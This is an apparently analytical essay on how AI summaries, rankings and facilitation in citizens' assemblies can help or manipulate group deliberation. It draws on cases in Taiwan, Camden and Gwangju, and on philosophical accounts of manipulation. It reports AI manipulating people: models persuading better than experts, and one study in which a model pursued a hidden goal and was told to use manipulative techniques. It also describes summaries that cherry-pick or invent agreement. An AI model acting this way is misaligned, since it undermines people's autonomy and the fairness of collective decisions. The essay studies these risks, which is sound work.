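# AI summaries, rankings and critique in group deliberation: telling help from manipulation

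## The deliberative room and what AI does in it

In deliberation, people exchange reasons about a shared question before deciding it or advising on it. Juries, committees and the panels of residents that some councils now consult all deliberate. Participants may change their minds, and they may finish with a recommendation that most of them support or a clearer understanding of where they disagree. Organisers have begun to use AI systems in these discussions, mostly large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. They may use them to summarise what people said, choose the points the group will discuss next, draft a joint statement, question a speaker's argument or keep the discussion moving.

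AI summaries, rankings and critique can help a group think. They can also steer it, shifting what members believe or decide towards some conclusions over others, whether or not anyone intended this. Steering is manipulation when it bypasses people's judgement instead of giving them reasons. Help and steering can look alike to participants, who have no quick way to check a clear, fair-sounding summary against two hours of talk.

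### Assemblies and platforms

Deliberative democracy is the view that a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind it, not merely from a count of preferences. According to Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, the theory requires that participants have relevant information and roughly equal chances to speak and be heard, that they argue for the common good rather than private advantage, and that the outcome be traceable to the discussion. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas made equal opportunity to speak one condition of what he called the ideal speech situation. Real discussions fall short of this ideal, partly because, as Sharoff (2026) points out in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, people who have not mastered institutional jargon struggle to make their case in institutions.

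*Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which argues for using AI to widen deliberation, cites studies of deliberation in which participants learned facts about policy and moved towards more moderate views. It attributes the moderation to reflection rather than pressure to conform. Surveys taken before and after the event cannot easily distinguish these two causes, and the same problem arises when AI joins the discussion.

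A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the wider population, who study a question, hear experts and make recommendations. Assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez and colleagues. One recent European Union panel had about 150 members from all 27 member states, who met for three sessions and produced 23 recommendations (The Brussels Times, *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy in call to close political gaps*). In a Deliberative Poll, a similar method, organisers survey a random sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing, hold small-group discussions and spend time with experts.

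An online deliberation platform is software that hosts this kind of exchange. Some put people into small live rooms to talk. Others, such as the open-source tool Polis, collect short written statements, let participants vote on one another's, and map where opinions cluster. Organisers often combine written voting with live talk. *Conversation Networks* (2025) describes how vTaiwan, a Taiwanese consultation process, holds facilitated meetings before Polis, which yield better statements to vote on, and further meetings after it, which turn the points of agreement into policy proposals.

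A *deliberative room* is a bounded group, meeting online or in person, whose members exchange reasons on a shared question and see the same AI outputs.

### Twelve residents and a street

To compare the AI's jobs, we can imagine twelve residents meeting to advise their council on whether to close a street to cars. Seven support the closure and four oppose it. The twelfth raises wheelchair access, which nobody else mentions.

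Seven of twelve is a bare majority, which is lost if one supporter changes sides. The wheelchair point is a minority view held by just one person. It may also be the most useful thing anyone says all evening, because a closure with no provision for wheelchair users could fail for that reason alone, however many people liked it.

The AI works from the residents' contributions, meaning anything they say, write or vote that the software takes as input.

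| Function | What goes in | What comes out | On the street closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Transcript, written comments, votes | A shorter text, often arranged by theme | A paragraph on the case for closure, the case against and (perhaps) access |
| Rank, select and compare | A set of contributions, with votes or predicted votes | An order, a shortlist or a side-by-side comparison | The three comments that the room will discuss next |
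| Draft a group statement | Each member's opinion, and sometimes criticism of an earlier draft | A text that the whole room might endorse | "Close the street at weekends, with an exemption for disabled residents" |
| Question and criticise | One member's argument, or the group's position | A question, an objection or a request for evidence | "Where would the deliveries go?" |
| Facilitate | Live speech or text, and a record of who has spoken | Turns, time limits, prompts to quiet members, changes of topic | An invitation to the twelfth resident to say more |

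Real systems mix these jobs. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, drafts group statements from individual opinions and then chooses among its drafts. A study by the OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, covers 50 cases in 22 countries. Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) reports that the most widespread uses are "sense-making" (which includes summarizing and finding patterns in comments), virtual assistants and translation.

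Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI can prompt reflection, synthesise opinions and moderate discussion without making judgements on the participants' behalf. That is true of the final vote but harder to accept for the steps before it. A summary has to be shorter than the discussion, so the software in effect decides whether wheelchair access gets its own sentence, a place under "other concerns" or no mention. Weinberg gives a larger, hypothetical example in which 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary folds them into a general category of "community impact". The residents still vote freely, but they base their votes on the software's account of the discussion.

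### Taiwan, Camden and Gwangju

On 23 March 2024 Taiwan's government asked 447 citizens how large online platforms should use AI against deepfakes and false information. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists the lab, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and a Taiwanese university as joint organisers. The ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes the method, a Deliberative Poll. Officials sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, received 1,760 valid replies and drew a sample to match the population by gender, age and region, but not by education. Nearly nine in ten participants had been to college.

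Stanford's software sorted the citizens into rooms of about ten with no human facilitator. It managed speaking order and time, gently encouraged people who said little, and showed a live transcript. Participants could interrupt and take a few seconds to correct errors in the transcript or the automatic summary, according to a meeting record, SayIt's *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX* (2024). Each room put two questions to a panel of experts. For the analysis afterwards, the organisers used Talk to the City, a tool that uses language models to find clusters of opinion, points of division and statements that might bridge them.

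Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says in a talk transcribed on SayIt that this produced a report from 45 rooms (the ministry counts 44) on the same day, when such a report usually takes days. Tang adds that more than 85% of participants agreed with the final bundle of policies. The ministry's figures, from a survey after the event, instead record support for single proposals, and several are near 85%. In that survey, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so most people must have agreed with both, although the two answers compete. Support for many proposals also fell during the day. Support for requiring platforms to disclose their algorithms fell the most, by 27.5 percentage points to 55.6%. Between the surveys before and after the event, the citizens talked, read a briefing and questioned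 experts, and the design gives no way to separate the software's effect on these shifts from other influences.

One rule in Taiwan is relevant to the twelfth resident. Tang says an idea moved up from a table only after its author had convinced the nine others there. The rule guards against cranks and coordinated lobbying, but it also stops a concern from moving up if one person holds it and the others do not share it or do not understand it.

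In London the AI did less than the launch suggested. Camden Council (2025) announced a conversation on adult social care that would use "the power of AI" to give thousands of residents a say. It was the first trial of Waves, a €1 million programme that the think tank Demos leads, which alternates between open online consultation and a small panel. More than 1,200 residents answered an opening question, 41 of them then deliberated over three online sessions, some 550 residents commented on the results, and 30 of the panel came back to finish the work. The council's process report, Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026), is frank about what became of each tool:

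- Remesh, a survey platform, let residents write an answer and vote on a random selection of other people's. An algorithm then predicted how they would have voted on the rest. The council did not use the predictions, because technical queries with the provider remained unresolved.
- PSi placed the panel in audio-only rooms and ran rounds of discussion and voting. Its AI analysis needed manual review, and people still had to do some of the facilitating.
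- KnowMore, a chatbot that answered questions from a fixed set of trusted documents, found hardly any users.

PSi also ranked 71 ideas for action the panel had brainstormed. Each participant discussed only some of them, in ten-minute rounds, and every round eliminated the ideas with the fewest votes. Camden Council trusts the panel's earlier ranking of ten broad priorities more, because a larger share of the panel had discussed each one. The council's companion report, *We Care* (2026), presents the list of actions as only an early step. The evidence on the discussions themselves is mixed. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that 83 to 93% of participants felt able to share their views in sessions where the groups largely ran themselves and the software nudged silent members. However, its author also heard plenty of silences.

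In the last phase, the panel wrote its expectations of the council, the government and others, and these received between 83 and 97% support. AI should not get credit for that agreement, because the organisers had by then gone back to using Zoom alone.

Kyunghyang Shinmun's *국민연금 개혁안 토론에 ‘인간과 AI의 협업’···시민 250명과 함께하는 ‘정책실험’*, a newspaper preview, describes a South Korean experiment planned for August 2026 that would give AI a much larger role. About 250 citizens in Gwangju would choose among three pension reforms without AI and type in their reasons, including the conditions on which they could accept the plan they chose. The AI would sort the reasons by age group and income and show the result. The citizens would debate further and vote again. The AI would then draft a fourth plan from the conditions they had named, and they would accept it, accept it with conditions or reject it, all within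 100 minutes. The organisers wanted to see whether the gap between generations and income groups narrowed after the AI's help. A narrower gap could come from people understanding one another or from an AI analysis that tilted everyone the same way.

### One output, many readers

A mistake in an AI's output can affect the opinion of everyone in a deliberating group, because they all read the same text. When someone asks a chatbot about the street closure privately, a mistake in the answer affects only that person's opinion.

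Suppose the residents each estimate what percentage of the street's traffic would move to the next street over, and their errors have a typical spread of *s* points. If the errors are independent, the high and low guesses partly cancel, and the error of the average has a spread of *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people. If the residents all read one AI summary that overstates the figure, and each adopts its bias of *b* points, every guess shifts up by *b*. These shifts don't cancel, so they raise the average by *b* however many people are in the room.

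With *s* = 12, *n* = 12 and *b* = 5, the independent part of the error falls to about 3.5 points, while the shared part stays at 5. The typical total error, √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*), is then about 6.1 points, compared with 3.5 without the summary. The same bias raises one person's typical error only from 12 points to 13, which hardly anyone would notice. The contrast is greater in a larger group. With 100 residents, the independent part falls to 1.2 points and the shared part is still 5.

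The model somewhat overstates how independent people's errors are in ordinary groups. People who talk influence each other even without AI, so their errors are never fully independent, and a confident neighbour can mislead a whole table. A summary influences every member at once and in the same words. Where one system serves dozens of rooms, as in Taiwan, it can influence all of them, and agreement between rooms then looks like independent confirmation when it may come from the shared system. People correct for this poorly. One obstacle to good deliberation that Enríquez and colleagues list is *correlation neglect*, in which people treat sources that depend on each other as if they were separate and grow too confident. A resident who hears the same traffic figure from five neighbours may count it as five pieces of evidence when there is only one.

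Giving each resident a separate summary would not easily solve the problem. If the same model wrote all the summaries, they would probably share much of its bias. If they differed in substance, the residents would argue from different facts, which Weinberg counts among the dangers of personalised information. One advantage of a common text is that twelve people who were present can check it, and the resident who raised wheelchair access will notice if that point is missing.

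How large *b* can become is a pressing question because AI systems now change opinions better than skilled people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations, in which AI was more persuasive than elite debaters and more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Those were one-to-one chats in which the AI had instructions to persuade, and most of the effect on attitudes had faded five to ten months later. The fading matters less for the citizens in Taiwan, who gave their answers the same day.

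## When influence on a group is help and when it is manipulation

People who learn something new sometimes ought to change their minds, so a large shift in opinion does not by itself show that an AI did anything wrong. Philosophers disagree about what separates this kind of influence from manipulation, which leads to different verdicts on the same AI output.

Suppose the twelve residents take a break and the AI gives them a one-page summary of their discussion. It sets out the arguments for and against closing the street accurately and clearly, but does not mention wheelchair access. When the residents vote again, three of the four opponents support the closure, raising its support from seven votes to ten. They say the summary answered their worries about deliveries and traffic.

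The page changed three votes compared with having no summary. To isolate the effect of the omission, we need to compare the page with a version that adds a sentence on access. We will assume that all three voters would have stayed opposed if they had read that version, at least until someone proposed an exemption for disabled people. On that assumption, the omission steered the group. Whether it also manipulated them depends on what manipulation is.

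### Four accounts of manipulation

Manipulation is often defined as influence that bypasses a person's reason, but Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) explains why this is a poor definition. The clearest example of such influence is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a hidden message makes someone buy a drink without any thought. Read literally, the definition excludes guilt trips and peer pressure, because the victims do think about what they are doing. If it covers every non-rational influence instead, it includes graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing smartly for an interview.

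The three residents read some arguments, weighed them and drew a reasonable conclusion, so nothing literally bypassed their reason. A newer version by the philosopher Massimo Renzo fits their case better. He thinks a manipulator uses people's reasoning while intentionally interfering with their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. Someone who deleted the point about access to win the vote would be relying on the residents to reason well from what was left.

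*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In one example, a martini lover worries about gaining weight. Friends who know this post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will see them, and the drinker stays sober that evening. The paper calls this manipulation because the friends secretly inserted themselves into the decision, even though the decision is good and nothing suggests that the articles are false. Openly parading martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink is not manipulation on this definition. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by the same three authors, adds that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people decide.

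The gap in the summary is less obvious than the summary itself, and it is harder to spot in a larger discussion. The twelve residents could notice it fairly easily, but in a consultation with 10,000 comments hardly anyone would have read enough to do so. The account does not easily explain nagging and peer pressure, which most people call manipulation even though they are obvious to their targets. The harm is also disputed. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that researchers must show by experiment, rather than assume, that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy.

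Noggle's own account centres on error. In 1996 he described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if too much of it goes to something less relevant. The residents' attention falls short in this way, since they think hard about deliveries and not at all about access. His 2025 "Mistake Account" adds pressure, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their better judgement. A summary can apply pressure too. "Nearly everyone now favours closure" may be true and useful, but it may also make a hesitant resident give in.

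Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's theory as focused on the influencer, who must intend the influence. In the 1996 version, the ideals used to judge the influence are also the influencer's own. Someone who left out wheelchair access because they sincerely thought it irrelevant would therefore not be manipulating anyone. The philosopher Anne Barnhill avoids this result by using ideals that are objectively in the target's interest.

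El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, turn from the influencer to the text and the way it works on people. Their definition of a manipulative AI output has three parts:

1. The output is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
2. It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
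3. It is likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

Rationally persuasive output shares the first part of this definition but works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. These definitions are practical because an auditor can apply them without knowing what anyone intended. The paper also lists specific mechanisms, including "cherry-picking", which means leaving out relevant information or sharing it selectively. It places cherry-picking in a group with an intermediate risk of harm, below deception and above personalisation.

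An example from El-Sayed and colleagues shows how hard it is to classify an omission. Someone persuades a person to give a child a nutritious meal, and the person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. El-Sayed and colleagues treat this as rational persuasion with a harmful outcome. The residents also acted sensibly on incomplete information, but the AI had processed a transcript that contained the missing fact. The residents would also expect a page headed "summary of the discussion" to cover the points that mattered. Both differences make the omission look more like cherry-picking. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that their distinction is hard to sustain in practice, because one conversation can contain both kinds of influence. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session.

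### Deliberate, accidental or cut for length

The wheelchair point could have disappeared because an organiser told the AI to leave it out, the model missed it, or the summary had a word limit. Most definitions of manipulation assume a manipulator with a purpose, so the last two cases are hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several ways to handle software that has no intentions of its own. We could drop the requirement of intent, deny that software manipulates, or say that it does so only in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk offers another option. He thinks manipulators are people who don't care whether their method shows others good reasons. On a related view, software is manipulative if its designers took too little care to stop it influencing people in manipulative ways.

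The table applies the accounts to each version of the omission.

| Account | An organiser removed the point | The model missed it | A word limit squeezed it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, read literally | No, the residents still reasoned | No | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, if the residents could not easily notice the gap | No, nobody was trying to influence them | No, unless someone chose the limit for this effect |
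| Causing a mistake (Noggle) | Yes, if the organiser thought the point relevant | No, nobody intended the mistake | No, with the same exception |
| Not caring about reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Only if nobody cared whether points went missing | Yes, if the organisers knew the risk and ignored it |
| Mechanism (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Yes | Probably | Probably, unless the page states what it leaves out |

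A word limit has predictable effects on which points a summary includes, even though it seems impartial. If a 120-word summary gives each of the twelve residents equal space, each gets ten words. "One resident asked how wheelchair users would get in" takes nine, so it would not fit in a 60-word summary, where each resident gets five. If the AI instead fills the space with the points that most people raised, a point from one person always comes last. Organisers can know this before the meeting, so the result is partly their choice. Klenk's account of manipulation fits this case better than accounts that require someone to want the point left out.

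The residents read the same page and cast the same votes in all three versions, so the steering is identical. Intent affects whom they should blame and what they should expect next. An organiser who hides one inconvenient point will probably hide others that hurt the same side. A model that misses points at random will hurt different sides on different occasions. A tight word limit will always hurt residents whose concerns nobody else shares.

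### Four tests and their counterexamples

The accounts suggest questions that an organiser could ask the group or test on the software. Each question leads to the wrong answer in some cases.

Susser and colleagues point out that the martini drinker would feel manipulated on learning why the articles had appeared. This suggests a *disclosure test*, in which we tell people how the AI influenced them and check whether it still influences them. The omission fails this test because we assumed that the three residents would have stayed opposed if they had read about access. But the result depends heavily on what we disclose, since naming the missing point would change three votes, while a note that "minor points may be missing" would probably change none.

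Some bad influence passes the disclosure test. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which politically biased models still influenced the decisions of people who knew about the bias. Nagging also keeps working after people recognise it. Good influence can also fail the test, since a resident might reject a sound argument about traffic after learning that an AI wrote it.

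The *reasons test* asks whether people can state the reason that moved them and whether that reason is sound. A resident who can only say that everyone else had agreed fails the test. The three who switched pass easily, because they cite deliveries and traffic, which are relevant, and what they read in the summary was true. The martini drinker passes too. The test covers only the reasons people have, so it cannot detect the ones they lack. It is also too strict with people who judge well but can't explain their judgment. El-Sayed and colleagues mention research suggesting that intuition and experience sometimes lead to better decisions under uncertainty than complex analysis does. A carer who has pushed a wheelchair around town for years may rightly distrust the plan before she can say why.

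An AI passes the *symmetry test* if it would have treated the opposite view the same way. Fisher and colleagues describe a related property, uniform neutrality, in which a model *M* gives roughly the same output for an input *x* whether the accompanying information about the user is *K* or *L*, written *M*(*x*|*K*) ≈ *M*(*x*|*L*). They extend the idea to topics, so a model should express much the same sentiment when asked how it feels about Trump as when asked about Obama.

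To apply the symmetry test to the street, an organiser could edit the transcript so that the twelfth resident says closure would *help* wheelchair users, because parked cars now block the dropped kerbs. If the AI includes this remark in its summary but leaves out the original, it favours closure. The organiser can run this check on an invented transcript before the meeting.

However, an AI that drops every point raised by only one person would pass this test. It treats supporters and opponents alike, but it still removes the access point each time, which favours what most of the group already thinks. The same worry applies to seeking consensus. Symmetry can also mislead when the evidence is unequal. If traffic counts contradict a resident's claim, a summary that gives both equal weight makes the claim look stronger than it is. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism".

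Finally, there is *later endorsement*, which means that people who learn how the AI influenced them still approve of that influence. Approving of the result is not enough, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to return, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. She might well be grateful, but it would still have been better to help her in some other way. Likewise, the three residents might come to love the car-free street, but that would not excuse the summary.

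Manipulation can also produce the approval that seems to justify it. Gaslighting, for example, makes people doubt the judgement they would need to object. Regret is not a reliable sign of manipulation either, because a decision based on an honest summary can turn out badly for reasons nobody could foresee. It may be better to ask people whether they accept the method before they know how it will affect them. For example, the residents could be asked whether they would accept a summary that leaves out anything only one person said, before they know whose point will be left out.

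Disclosure works best of the four for the missing wheelchair point, provided it names the point, but somebody has to notice the omission first.

### The objection that no summary is neutral

A sceptic might reject these distinctions, arguing that every summary steers its readers because it leaves something out and puts something first, and that "manipulative" is just a name for steering we dislike. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice looks that push people towards better decisions, argue similarly. A surgeon describing an operation has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and the order may affect what the patient chooses.

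The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers inevitably bump into one another. If one passenger deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes, he isn't excused because some bumping was inevitable. The same reasoning applies to an organiser who deliberately deletes the access point. It doesn't help much with a word limit or a model's mistake, where nobody meant to disadvantage anyone.

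Fisher and colleagues accept the sceptic's premise and reject the conclusion. They argue that full political neutrality is impossible because a moderate view is also a political position, and because saying nothing favours the stronger side. Nor can anyone fully judge whether an act was neutral in its consequences or in its intent. There are technical obstacles too. Training data and human feedback carry biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still lean one way in a particular answer. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. These fit a deliberating group unevenly:

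- *Refusal* and *avoidance* mean declining to answer, or giving related information instead. The residents would be left with their memories of the discussion, which may favour whoever spoke most confidently.
- *Reasonable pluralism* means presenting every reasonable view. This would bring back the access point, but it makes the summary longer, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable.
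- *Output transparency* and *system transparency* mean labelling the bias of an answer or of a whole system. A label such as "this page omits points that one person raised" is honest, though it does not restore the point.
- *Uniform neutrality* is the property behind the symmetry test.
- *Reflective neutrality* means matching each user's own bias. Supporters and opponents of the closure would then read different accounts of the same meeting.
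- *Neutrality through diversity* relies on several systems with different biases. Residents could compare summaries from two or three models, but this helps less if the models lean the same way. Fisher and colleagues say that most models leaned liberal when they wrote.

If perfect neutrality does not exist, their answer leaves it unclear what an approximation gets closer to. Some of the eight methods also conflict. Uniform neutrality requires the same answer for everyone, while reflective neutrality requires a different one for each person. A system that improves on one gets worse on the other, so no single scale of neutrality covers both.

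This criticism still allows a more modest claim, that we can compare two summaries on a stated property. The page that mentions wheelchair access represents one more resident than the page that doesn't, whatever we think about cars. A meeting summary is also easier to check than a chatbot's answer to a political question, because there is a transcript. Anyone can look up whether a resident raised wheelchair access, even though nobody can identify the neutral position on the street closure.

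An experiment by Fisher and colleagues gives some support to the idea of degrees. They put political questions to several language models and recorded which approximation each answer used. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21%. But the researchers chose the desired behaviour themselves, and GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own. People who checked a small sample agreed with the labels 75% of the time. The models are now old, and the experiment tested answers to single questions, not summaries of a discussion. It shows that some models are more one-sided than others, but not whether balanced answers steer readers less.

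### Informing people and misleading them at once

An AI output can teach people something true and still lead them to a worse conclusion, so AI outputs are hard to place on a single line from helpful to manipulative.

For example, suppose five considerations bear on the closure, and a fully informed resident would weigh them as follows: safety +3, cleaner air +2, deliveries −1, diverted traffic −1 and wheelchair access −4. The total is −1, a slight case against the plan as it stands. One opponent knows only about deliveries and traffic, so her total is −2. The summary tells her about safety and air, which brings her total to +3, and she votes for the closure. She now knows four of the five considerations instead of two, and everything she has learned is true, but her total has gone from one point away from the fully informed total to four points away.

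The weights are invented, and reasons rarely add up so neatly, but the same pattern can occur whenever people learn more about one side of a question than the other. The summary did inform her, and it would count as a success if judged by a quiz on the facts.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to keep separate measures. It reports nine studies of deliberate persuasion on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal in two conditions. In one, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques; in the other, they gave no such instruction and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards, which also favoured one side.

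The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, because good arguments can change minds too. How often the model used the techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed. Participants chatted individually with a model that had a side to argue, so the results don't show how often an ordinary summariser manipulates. They do suggest that searching a summary for manipulative language is a poor way to predict how many votes it will change. The number of votes it changes is also poor evidence of manipulation.

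The direction of a shift in opinion also doesn't show whether the influence was help or manipulation. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, compare opinion changes after AI chats with those in Deliberative Polls, and they caution that a match does not show that the same mechanism caused both. Rewarding an AI for leaving opinions unchanged wouldn't help either. Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, warn that such an AI might stop people from changing their minds even when they want to. If the summary had left out the good answer to the worry about deliveries, the three opponents might have stayed opposed, and the AI would have influenced them even though their votes didn't change.

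## Whether a summary reports what the room said

Anyone with a transcript can check whether a summary is accurate, even when people disagree about whether it manipulated its readers. *Fidelity* is the degree to which a summary reports what participants said, in the proportions and with the reasons they gave. A page about the street closure could omit wheelchair access, describe a seven-to-four split as broad agreement, or report that four people object without giving their reasons, which were deliveries and traffic.

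### Six steps from talk to text

Summarising software often works in stages, and each stage mostly sees only what the previous one passed on. Suppose the twelfth resident says, "How would wheelchair users get in? My neighbour needs a taxi to her door, so I can't back a full closure." This remark can go wrong at any of six steps:

1. *Transcription* turns speech into text, unless people type their contributions. The software may mishear a word or miss a quiet speaker, and it usually loses the tone of voice. If the microphone doesn't pick up the remark, no later step can restore it.
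2. *Splitting* cuts a long text into pieces. A cut after the first sentence separates the question from the taxi, which is the reason behind it, and the reason may then disappear.
3. *Theme extraction* produces a list of topics from the pieces. The model may merge distinct views, for example by putting wheelchair users and delivery vans under "access". A loading bay at the end of the street would satisfy the drivers but not the neighbour.
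4. *Assignment* labels each contribution with the themes it contains, and the labels give the counts. If the model files the remark under "supports closure with exemptions", the summary will report eight supporters instead of seven. That is invented agreement, because the resident never said that an exemption would be enough.
5. *Drafting* turns the themes and counts into prose. "I can't back a full closure" may become "one resident asked about access", which keeps the topic but softens an objection into a query.
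6. *Review* gives a person the chance to correct the draft. Reviewers can notice a false sentence by reading the page, but to notice a missing one they have to know what people said.

The transcript of a short meeting may fit into a single request to a language model, which then does steps 2 to 5 at once. There are fewer points at which a remark can be lost, but there is no list of themes or labels to inspect.

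### Counting people or counting positions

The summary that gives the cases for and against closure but leaves out wheelchair access covers 11 of the 12 residents, or 92%, and two of their three distinct positions, or 67%. An organiser could truthfully advertise either figure as the summary's coverage.

The two figures are special cases of one formula. Let *n*ᵢ be the number of people who hold position *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the summary includes that position and 0 if it doesn't. Then

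coverage = Σ *n*ᵢ^α *c*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ^α

where α sets how much numbers matter. With α = 1, every person counts equally and the page scores 92%. With α = 0, every position counts equally and it scores 67%. A compromise of α = ½ gives 82%. Nothing in the transcript tells the organiser which α is correct, because the choice depends on whose views the summary ought to protect.

If developers tune a summariser to cover as many people as possible, it will first drop views that only one person holds. Dropping such a view lowers coverage by 8 percentage points in a room of twelve, but by only a hundredth of a point in a consultation with 10,000 responses. Counting positions instead of people protects these views, but it gives one person's far-fetched idea the same weight as a view held by seven. It also rewards people who split one complaint into several.

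Somebody must also decide what counts as a separate position. If two opponents care about deliveries and the other two about diverted traffic, there are four positions and the page covers 75% of them. If the software treats wheelchair access as one more reason against closure, there are two positions and the same page covers 100%. If we score a system against its own list of themes, it can therefore improve its score by merging them.

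This conflict between measures also appears in tests of real models. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) scores twelve language models on political balance in news summaries, with separate measures for equal fairness and ratio fairness. As the names suggest, equal fairness means an even split between sides, and ratio fairness means matching the proportions in the source. Google's Gemma-3 12B had the least bias of the twelve on equal fairness and the most on ratio fairness.

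A third question is whether to check a summary for the opinions or the social groups it represents. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that early research on fair summaries checked whether they reflected the social groups in the source, while newer work also checks the range of opinions. Suppose the twelfth resident isn't disabled, but one of the seven supporters is. A summary that quotes this supporter and drops the wheelchair point would pass a check on disability but fail a check on opinions.

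Automatic scores may miss the problem. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* cites research in which summaries with similar overall meanings still suppressed minority views. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) points out that most common scoring methods come from news summarisation and that researchers had not validated them for summaries of people's perspectives. Its method generates several summaries and keeps the one that scores best on measures the paper has checked. This beat other methods in the paper's tests, but it will still tend to underrepresent any view that the chosen measure undervalues.

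### DeliberationBank and its judge

Asking people whether a summary represents them avoids some of these problems. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* and published the results as a dataset, DeliberationBank. They collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, 3,000 opinions in all. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and five were open, such as how to improve tipping.

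Five language models summarised sets of these opinions, producing 750 summaries. A further 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion on a question and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- *representativeness*, or how far it reflected their own perspective
- *informativeness*, or how much useful information it gave
- *neutrality*, or how balanced it was
- *policy approval*, or whether they would accept policymakers using it

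They also compared it with a second summary on the same dimensions.

None of these raters had contributed to the summaries they rated, so a high score for representativeness means that the summary happened to contain a view like the rater's own, not that it reported the rater correctly. The participants also never talked to one another, so the study doesn't show how well a summary would handle the replies and changes of mind in a real deliberation.

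Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to score more summaries than people could read. They used 3,600 of the human assessments for training and the other 900 for testing. The model reads a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts how that person would rate the summary. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general-purpose models they tried as judges, was about 0.20. DeliberationJudge took 0.03 seconds per judgement, while most of the others took eight or more.

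This is a clear improvement, but a correlation of 0.48 accounts for only about 23% of the variation in people's ratings. General models also did better when given examples. With five, GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representativeness, compared with 0.50 for DeliberationJudge. DeliberationJudge's ranking of the five summarising models on representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, but a random order would do at least that well about one time in six.

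The judge's accuracy also fell sharply on new subjects. Zhu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with questions about phones in schools and flexible working, using 100 new opinions and 100 new raters for each. The correlation dropped from 0.47 to 0.20 on representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 on informativeness. A council therefore can't count on the judge to distinguish a good summary of its street meeting from a bad one.

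Zhu and colleagues used DeliberationJudge to compare 18 models, all now old, on the original ten questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ran from 0.550 for the smallest model to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini, or roughly 3.4 to 4.0 on the raters' five-point scale. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

To look more closely at minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. All 18 models represented those who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 (about 0.6 points on the five-point scale) on tariffs and was about 0.02 (about 0.2 points) on an open-ended question about how AI had changed people's lives. The tariff gap slightly exceeds the difference in average score between the best and worst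 models, so a better model would not necessarily close it. The researchers think the gap was wider on tariffs because fewer people placed themselves in the minority on that question.

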